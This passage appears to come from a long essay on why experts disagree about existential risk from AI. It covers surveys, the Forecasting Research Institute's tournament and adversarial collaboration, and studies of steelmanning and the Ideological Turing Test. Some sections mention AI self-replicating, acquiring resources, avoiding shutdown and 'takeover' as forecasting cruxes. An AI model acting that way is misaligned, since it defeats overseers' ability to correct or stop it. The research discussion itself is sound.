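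She answered at greater length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have joined or refused because of the extinction questions. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Half of the respondents saw a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The team asked about extinction in several ways, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. Among people who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%.

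This is a strong answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich, who was complaining about the questions. People who have hardly considered the subject may give the same number as everyone else because they share a sense of the danger, or because the question suggested a small number that seemed respectable. AI Impacts mentions another study in which people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace points out that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. The *FAQ* does not discuss whether respondents should have to assume high-level machine intelligence.

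Grace accepts that wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest AI Impacts survey, from 2024. According to a report in the Hungarian press, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment on the general question had risen from 5% to 10%. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. One would expect the dates to be close, since occupations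 are made up of tasks, and the team does not know why they are 56 years apart. Supporters of either worldview could cite the same survey for the date that suits them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts drew a similar objection. The institute asked panelists to choose among scenarios for AI in 2030. A commenter on the online forum post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* argued that even the slowest scenario assumed too much progress, which would have left experts who expected less without a suitable answer.

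In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, which they say hides diversity and uncertainty. For their own survey, in the summer of 2024, they asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote a response. About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", citing Narayanan and Kapoor.

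That conclusion also depends on what the survey asked and how the team sorted the answers. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry most about misinformation, because it is already here. The team counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these come to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category, which is close to the figure for malicious use. But combining malicious use with other kinds of misuse and overuse gives nearly 25%. And 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that as a long-run prediction, but it hardly shows that researchers share their view.

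Each team has criticised the other's methods. AI Impacts says the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey. The 4% figure is roughly the share whose answers they analysed. Unlike AI Impacts, they did not pay respondents.

Results can depend as much on which experts are asked as on how the questions are worded. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more about the newest systems, or they may have absorbed their colleagues'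 expectations, and interviews alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The large surveys probably include too few company researchers. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks this is true of its 2024 sample, because these researchers now publish less at the conferences where the team finds people to invite.

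## Studies that put opposing forecasters in contact

Surveys and podcast interviews record each expert's views separately. To find out whether contact with the other side changes those views, researchers have to bring opponents together, give them time and ask for their forecasts before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice for AI risk, with 169 people in 2022 and 22 in 2023.

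### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, taking experts and superforecasters through four stages of discussion. It rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander describes the hope that the two groups would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and converge, but they did not converge.

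The groups disagreed most about AI. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about the near future. For instance, experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

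Critics suspected that the two sides had not really engaged with each other. One participant recalled that comments and messages fell off over the months. McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the argument in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

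### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration on a single question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people were alive.

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to give more than 10%. It began its search with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. On both sides, it looked for people who explained themselves well and seemed collaborative.

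Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the other discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

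Some of that difference came from extra preparation for the sceptics. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The preparation was a good test of whether the superforecasters had simply never heard the arguments, but a weaker test of whether the experts had heard too little from sceptics.

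### How far the forecasts moved

The table shows each group's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence. In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth. The odds implied by the concerned median were about 330 times those implied by the sceptical median at the start and about 210 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The sceptics didn't move as a group. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another changed a forecast only to correct a typing error.

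Even this movement owed little to the discussions. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the public and regulators were beginning to react. Three of the six concerned participants who moved said they did so because society was taking the risk more seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would fall short of one, and the sixth gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without talking to opponents, so nobody can tell how much the contact contributed.

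Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to shift opinions somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars usually had new experimental results, while the 2023 forecasters could exchange only arguments and existing evidence about an event that might be 77 years away.

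### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, the institute asked every participant for each side's three best arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers under headings and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

| Argument | Whose argument | Did opponents list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction needs many things to go wrong | Sceptics | Yes |
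| Killing everyone is hard | Sceptics | Yes |
| Theory without real examples deserves little weight | Sceptics | Yes |
| People will probably keep AI under control | Sceptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm many people | Sceptics | Not as a heading |
| 2100 is too soon | Sceptics | Not as a heading |
| Avoiding extinction needs many things to go right | Concerned | Not as a heading |
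| Past frequencies are a poor guide to new technologies | Concerned | Yes |
| Progress is fast | Concerned | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Concerned | Yes |
| Alignment is hard | Concerned | Yes |
| Incentives make developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

Opponents listed nine of the twelve, which is a fairly good match. Some answers went beyond listing. For example, a sceptic with the alias Blake wrote his summary in the voice of an irritated opponent, complaining that the sceptics had no answer on instrumental convergence, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding".

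The two sceptical arguments without a matching heading concern timing and the goals AIs will have, which Rosenberg and colleagues identify as the two themes underlying the long-term dispute. Individual concerned participants did mention these themes. One said that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to, and another named the delay from integrating AI into the economy as the sceptics' most interesting point. Participants could give only three answers, so they may also have left out arguments they understood.

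Rosenberg and colleagues report that sceptics often gave, as one of the best arguments for concern, that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely. The concerned participants made this argument much less often. Someone who puts the risk at 25% hardly needs it, because a danger that large would worry most people without any special principle of caution. But it is one of the few arguments for concern that a person can accept while still putting the risk at 0.1%. The sceptics may have picked the part of the other side's case that made most sense given their own forecasts, which is the usual risk with steelmanning. But the question asked for the "best" arguments, so a sceptic could have named precaution because he found it the most convincing, without thinking that his opponents relied on it.

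The sceptic Flint summarised the concerned case as a warning about "super-sentient" AI. The concerned participants' own summaries don't mention sentience, and their argument works just as well for a machine that feels nothing. Another sceptic, Gus, said he used "sentience" to mean something like independent agency, so Flint may have meant only a very capable system. But an opponent who took the word literally could think the sceptics had completely misunderstood the argument.

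This is better evidence of understanding than anything in the surveys, but the test was less strict than an Ideological Turing Test. The researchers who judged the match knew which side had written each answer, gave no scores and did not ask opponents to mark the summaries. The institute had also chosen participants partly because they seemed collaborative, and such people probably summarise opponents better than the average rebuttal writer. Nobody measured how well the groups understood each other before the project, so the study can't show whether eight weeks of contact helped.

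Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. Some participants added that the other side still misunderstood their arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach.

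Ezra Karger, who led the study with Josh Rosenberg, defended the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thought participants largely understood each other by the end, though he accepted that readers might disagree. He added that any study could be criticized for shallow engagement, and that he saw no evidence people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. That is a reasonable reply to critics who never say how much engagement would be enough, but 1,000 hours of the same discussion might still not teach anyone to predict an opponent's reactions. Participants forecast how they themselves would react to dozens of possible events. The institute could also have asked them to predict an opponent's answers, which would have tested a much more demanding kind of understanding.

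### Scoring a crux

The institute also wanted to know what would change people's minds before 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that took people about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour.

For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers used these answers and each participant's overall forecast to calculate the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen. For example, suppose a participant puts the overall risk at 25%, gives an event a 20% chance of happening, and would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it happened. Her forecast if it doesn't happen must then be 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

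A good crux needs a reasonable chance of going either way, and the answer has to make a real difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these in a score they call the value of information. Their worked examples match a standard formula based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a person is. For a probability p, entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is zero when p is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, the value of information is

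H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))].

This is the amount of uncertainty a person expects to lose by learning the answer. With natural logarithms, the person in the example starts with an entropy of 0.562. It would fall to 0.232 if the event happened and rise to 0.608 if it didn't, for an average of 0.533. She therefore expects to lose about 0.029, or 5% of her uncertainty about the catastrophe.

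That was a typical result for a concerned participant's own best crux. For a sceptic whose forecast was 1%, the equivalent was an event with a 20% chance of happening, which would change the forecast to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it did not. So for half of the people in each group, even the most informative question in the set would remove at most about 5 to 10% of their uncertainty.

A crux that matters to one person may not reduce a disagreement between two people, so the researchers also calculated how much closer each answer would bring pairs of opponents. By this measure, the best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could do three things: devise strategies to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment.

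For this question, the typical pair was Blake, a sceptic who forecast 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who forecast 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR did not find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. A negative result is more likely, so on average the two should end up slightly closer. Using a weighted average of the two outcomes, the gap would narrow by about one point. By the researchers' own measure, which isn't a simple difference between percentages, it would narrow by 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

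Resolving the best available crux would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place. The two sides would move closer mainly if nothing alarming happened and the concerned side became a little less worried.

Some popular subjects of argument hardly mattered to either side. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if American economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, if the government required tests of AI systems before release, or if AI risk became a partisan issue. These were ten-minute forecasts by a small group, and some participants disliked the wording of some questions. Still, two people could settle an argument about AI and growth without either changing their mind about catastrophe.

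### Why a sceptic cannot expect to move far

These small expected changes need not be a sign of stubbornness, even on the sceptics' side. Anyone who starts at 0.1% and follows the rules of probability has to expect small changes, because Bayes' rule requires the probabilities she might hold later to average out to the one she holds now. She therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance that some piece of news will raise her forecast to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. For news that would raise it to 25%, the limit is 0.4%, or one chance in 250.

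The rule allows a concerned participant to expect much larger changes in her forecast. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% can coherently assign up to a 75% chance to news that would bring her estimate close to zero, as long as the alternative would make her almost certain of catastrophe.

A sceptic can still truthfully say that certain evidence would change her mind a great deal. If METR found the three abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but she gives that result only a 1% chance. Someone on the other side may hear "I don't expect to change my mind" as "nothing could change my mind". The arithmetic supports only the first statement, and it doesn't show that 0.1% was a sensible starting forecast.

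### Different events behind one "yes"

Two people who answer the same question may have different events in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may take a "yes" to mean a system defying governments that are trying to turn it off, while someone who thinks AI is fairly safe may picture a laboratory curiosity that only technically meets the definition. Each would then give a sensible answer about how much a "yes" would matter, but might find the other's answer absurd.

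The METR question has this problem. James, a sceptic, pointed out that the abilities might exist in a form that counted as "Yes, but only barely". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary saw two ways to interpret avoiding deactivation. It could mean that a system rents space from several cloud companies and starts a new copy whenever someone deletes one, or that it breaks into secure private computing centres and keeps running there, which the commenter thought would take a human team of engineers. Two forecasters could agree about what each version would prove but disagree about which one a "yes" would probably mean.

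People can picture much the same event and still disagree about what it would mean for the risk from AI. The institute asked participants how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The concerned median was 43% and the sceptical median was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But opinions on what such growth would mean for the risk did not divide by camp. Ten of the 22 participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought that if the economy could grow that fast without disaster, people must have found ways to control AI. The concerned participants themselves split five to six, so a person's camp doesn't safely predict how they will read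 a piece of evidence.

### Whose opinion would count

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the concerned group's median forecast would drop from 25% to 6%, but most sceptics would not change their forecasts. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would give at least a 5% chance of extinction. If that happened, the sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1%.

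Gus said he would ignore the alignment researchers because they thought very differently from him. If they couldn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them just because they had changed their minds. He may have understood their arguments well but not trusted their judgment.

The answer to the same question would probably widen the disagreement between the two sides. Both groups thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, in which case the concerned participants would become slightly more worried and the sceptics' views would stay the same.

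Rosenberg and colleagues propose that people rely on their peers mainly for information, because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust suggests that person has learned something new. They admit that conformity could also be the reason. When someone publicly switches sides on AI, it may therefore do little to persuade the other side, unless they already trusted that person.

### Agreement in the long run

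The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Karger suggested in the interview that the two sides may still have imagined different systems. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

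The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The medians come from separate questions, so the columns need not add up to 100%.) For this century, the groups disagreed by a factor of about 250 over existential catastrophe, but by less than a factor of five over the wider set of outcomes. Over a thousand years, they gave a 40% and a 30% chance that something on the list would happen. That question covers a longer period and includes milder disasters, so the similar forecasts don't show agreement about extinction. They do show that "sceptic" is a misleading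 name for some of these people. Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake considered himself concerned about AI. A concerned participant who assumed that the other group felt safe would have been wrong.

The sceptics' reasons overlap with parts of the normal-technology view. They expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before new systems come into wide use. They gave a median chance of about 20% that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. They also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a class of novel maths problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, so they were not simply pessimistic about AI's abilities.

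### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues think the remaining disagreement often came from broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction needs special evidence. The concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They therefore saw being much less intelligent than something else as dangerous in itself, and thought survival needed explaining more than extinction did.

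This difference affects how people calculate the risk. Both sides argued that the other's scenario needs many things to happen together. If extinction requires ten steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival requires five safeguards to hold, each with a 94% chance, the risk is about 27%. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians, and none of the individual probabilities looks extreme. Each side can check the other's calculation and object only to the choice of which events to count.

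The groups also disagreed about how far to trust theory. Both gave a 5% chance that alignment researchers would find a solution by 2030 that most careful thinkers agreed should work in principle. If that happened, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change. The sceptics were more impressed by demonstrations. Trust may again explain part of the difference, because the concerned side would have chosen the panel that decided whether the solution counted.

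The account of different outlooks is the researchers' interpretation of what people wrote and said. They did not measure anyone's general outlook before the project and check whether it predicted the forecasts. Still, the account fits the finding that arguments about AI persuaded so few people, since most of those arguments did not address people's starting points.

### The first results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute published a report on them that September, which its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Across three tests of language models and the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard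 at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the AI results do not settle the matter in the experts' favour, as someone who worries about AI might expect them to. The questions also covered subjects such as the price of green hydrogen, on which both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. A score based mostly on AI questions might have shown a clearer difference between the groups, but there were only four AI results.

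These surprises don't oblige the sceptics to worry much more, either. In the 2023 study, most questions about what AI would be able to do were weak cruxes for them. The median sceptic said that AI solving novel maths problems would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.12%. A sceptic who badly misjudged the Olympiad but didn't change her forecast of catastrophe may therefore be doing what she said she would. Opponents who thought she was unworried mainly because she doubted AI's capabilities will see this as a refusal to learn.

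In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a larger panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and planned to ask them for forecasts roughly every month. Through 2026 the panel has been a repeated survey, with no organized debate between opponents. It could still help fill the gap in the 2023 study by showing how much experts change their forecasts in response to news without such a debate. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning some panelists to meet opponents and others not to.

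### Newcomers and experts at a public event

People who already know the arguments may change their views less than people who are hearing them for the first time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, one of the five alignment researchers named in the 2023 crux, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

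Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose a probability range for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
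| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The pattern is clear except among the experts, where the 20% who lowered their forecasts were only two people. Before the event, people's forecasts had little to do with how much they knew about the subject, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved further.

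This result does not show that commitment stops people from taking in arguments, because Kestin and Soares grouped people by how familiar they said they were with the subject, not by how committed they were to a view. An open-minded expert would also keep her view after hearing an argument she had already considered, because she would learn nothing new from it. Separating the effects of familiarity and commitment would require studying people who know the arguments well but have not taken a side, and people who have taken a side without knowing the arguments.

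The event was also one-sided. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study, and most of the audience came because of a title about the end of humanity. Although the survey was anonymous, some may have raised their answers because they could guess what he hoped for. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An audience that expected AI to spread slowly might have reacted differently. Nobody asked the audience to explain either side's case, so the newcomers may have become more worried without understanding the sceptics' arguments any better.

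## Trials of methods for understanding an opponent

People can learn to state the other side's case about AI without changing their minds, and the reverse is also possible. Researchers who test methods for improving debate usually measure only understanding or only changes of opinion, or something else, such as how much the two sides like each other. Some of the methods recommended most often in the AI dispute have hardly been tested.

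### Steelmanning

Steelmanning should stop critics from choosing a weak target, which is tempting when they want the argument to fail. It differs from the principle of charity and from Rapoport's rules, though people often equate them. Charity in Davidson's sense helps an interpreter work out what a speaker means, whereas a critic who steelmans takes an argument she already understands, or thinks she does, and changes it to make it stronger.

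The philosopher Daniel Dennett published Rapoport's rules in 2013, from his memory of a correspondence with the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Under these rules, a critic first restates the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." Next, she lists points of agreement, mentions anything she has learned from the target, and only then criticises. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out that people sometimes confuse the rules with steelmanning. Dennett asks for a fair account, which doesn't have to be stronger than the original.

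In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger (2022) argues that steelmanning can get in the way of understanding, because a critic who supplies a better belief is no longer answering the factual question of what someone believes. He thinks "charity" is an even worse guide, because people use the word for finding out what someone thinks, for improving an argument and for being friendly. He quotes Karnofsky, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

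The AI Futures Project's argument about adoption shows how a well-meant steelman can go wrong. The wording of all three versions below is illustrative.

| Version | Argument |
|---|---|
| Original | Slow adoption elsewhere would not delay rapid AI progress, because the users who matter most are the AI companies, and they adopt their own tools quickly. |
| A steelman the project would probably reject | AI could transform the world quickly because it is software, so hospitals and law firms can adopt it much faster than factories adopted electric motors. |
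| A restatement the project would probably sign | AI companies can automate their own research even if most other organisations adopt AI slowly. The far more capable systems that result could then help to remove the obstacles elsewhere. |

A supporter of the normal-technology view might write this steelman. He assumes that adoption across the economy sets the pace, so he strengthens the argument by supposing that adoption is faster. The project might well accept faster adoption as a separate point, since Alexander has argued that doctors are taking up AI quickly. But if the supporter then shows that hospitals are slow, he will think he has refuted the project's argument, even though the project had already granted that they might be slow.

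Replacing an opponent's argument can also cause trouble later in the discussion. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Bensinger quotes, advises anyone who offers a steelman to expect the reply that "the exact argument for X is important to my later conclusions". For example, someone who expects rapid change because hospitals and law firms adopt AI quickly would expect to see it coming. But if they expected it to start inside a few AI companies, they would have reason to fear that the public will get little warning, and so to want the transparency rules that *AI 2027* supporters ask for.

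*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper in argumentation theory, calls a wrongly strengthened argument an "iron man" and treats it as a fallacy, like the straw man. It also describes the "weak man", in which a critic reports an opponent's argument accurately but picks a poor one. For example, a critic of the superintelligence view does this if he quotes a wild forecast from social media word for word and presents it as the best the other side can offer. A restatement can therefore be accurate and still give a false picture of the opposing case.

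*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a 2024 reply to Bensinger, defends steelmanning as the ordinary practice. The best argument for it is probably that people often care much more about whether a claim is true than about what a particular person thinks. If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the limits of forecasting fails as written, a government official still needs to know whether a better argument leads to the same conclusion. Bensinger accepts much of this, since he recommends steelmen for thinking of new possibilities. He and his critics disagree mainly about how often that is the goal.

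A critic who constructs a more plausible version of an opponent's view can benefit from it without causing confusion if she says which version is hers. Yudkowsky makes an exception for people who say, in effect, "on my assumptions, the most plausible thing that sounds like your view is this." The opponent can then correct the assumptions as well as the argument.

Nobody seems to have tested whether steelmanning improves understanding, but Younis has tested how onlookers react to restatements. His participants read six short dialogues in which one speaker recommended a charity and another argued for a different one. Before arguing, the second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, misstated it or did not restate it. In a pre-test, readers rated the accurate restatements only 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy on average, compared with 2.54 for the misstatements. A restatement that a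 researcher meant to be faithful may therefore not seem very faithful to others.

Two hundred people then rated how trustworthy the second speaker was, and another 200 rated how reasonable the reply was. Speakers who misstated their opponent's case were rated about 0.4 points lower out of 7 for trustworthiness than those who restated it accurately, and their replies about 0.7 points lower for reasonableness. But speakers who restated the case accurately were trusted no more than those who went straight to their own argument. Rapoport and Dennett had expected a restatement to make a critic more persuasive by showing that she understands the view. Onlookers may give little credit for showing this understanding. The person who holds the view might give more, but Younis did not study that person.

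Younis also reviews a 2009 experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which people chose between two candidates for office. Using a straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate who used it when participants thought the election was in a distant state. Readers with little at stake in the AI dispute might likewise favor a writer who caricatures the other side.

### The Ideological Turing Test

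The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test on Econlib in 2011, after fellow economist Paul Krugman said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

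With six people in the room, voters guessing at random would pick the impostor about one time in six, so an impostor should hope for about a sixth of the votes. Caplan added that a fair comparison needs people of the same kind, such as intellectuals with intellectuals, and preferably from the same field. The test is meant to expose people who overrate their understanding, including those with an illusion of asymmetric insight.

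Caplan also thought that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. This can't hold for both sides of a yes-or-no question, because "yes" and "no" can't both become less likely. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for example, could list most of each other's arguments and still disagreed about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The test could be informative only if one side passed and the other failed, and even then the side that passed might have done so only because it had more contact with its opponents.

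Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into a measurement in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people online, 100 from each side of three British controversies. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give, and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

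An imitation met the strict standard if a rater on the side it imitated chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative standard if its rating was at least the average for genuine reasons, rounded to a whole number.

| Writers | Imitated | Met strict standard | Met relative standard | Mean rating of imitations | Mean rating of genuine reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% | 4.46 | 4.49 |
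| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% | 5.81 | 6.00 |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | For | 54% | 54% | 5.21 | 5.96 |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | Against | 49% | 54% | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Leave voters (Brexit) | Remain voters | 46% | 64% | 4.88 | 5.12 |
| Remain voters (Brexit) | Leave voters | 44% | 66% | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The imitations did almost as well as the genuine reasons on veganism and Brexit, and somewhat worse on vaccines. Under the relative standard, Brand and colleagues found no clear difference between the two sides of any dispute. The vegans' 32% is weak evidence of failure, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons from other non-vegans. That also made the relative standard very easy for vegans to meet, because a reason could pass if non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

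The test was also easier than Caplan's in other ways. Raters could not ask questions, and the researchers rewrote reasons in the first person where necessary and removed insults, such as a remark about "idiots" who expect a vaccine to make them magnetic. This editing made sense if the aim was to test whether people know the other side's reasons, but it hid some of the contempt that would have given an impostor away. Of the four levels of understanding, Brand and colleagues measured whether people can list reasons that opponents endorse, which is easier than passing as a believer.

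They also found that people who passed thought slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, about 38% of those who failed and 41% of those who passed denied that their opponents were ignorant. On veganism, under the strict standard, 44% of those who failed and 70% of those who passed denied that their opponents were immoral, but the difference shrank to two points under the relative standard. Contempt may prevent understanding, so it isn't clear that understanding reduces contempt.

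People who said they often researched the topic or discussed it with opponents were no better at imitating them. If that held for AI, a researcher who has followed the dispute for years might do no better than someone who follows it occasionally. But someone can spend hours a week on the subject and read only their own camp's websites.

Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols, in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, came closer to testing whether people can pass as supporters of the other party. In 2019 they asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", assigning the party at random. Writers could earn a bonus by convincing most readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned more for correctly telling real ones from fakes. These readers did no better than chance, even with statements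 supporting their own party.

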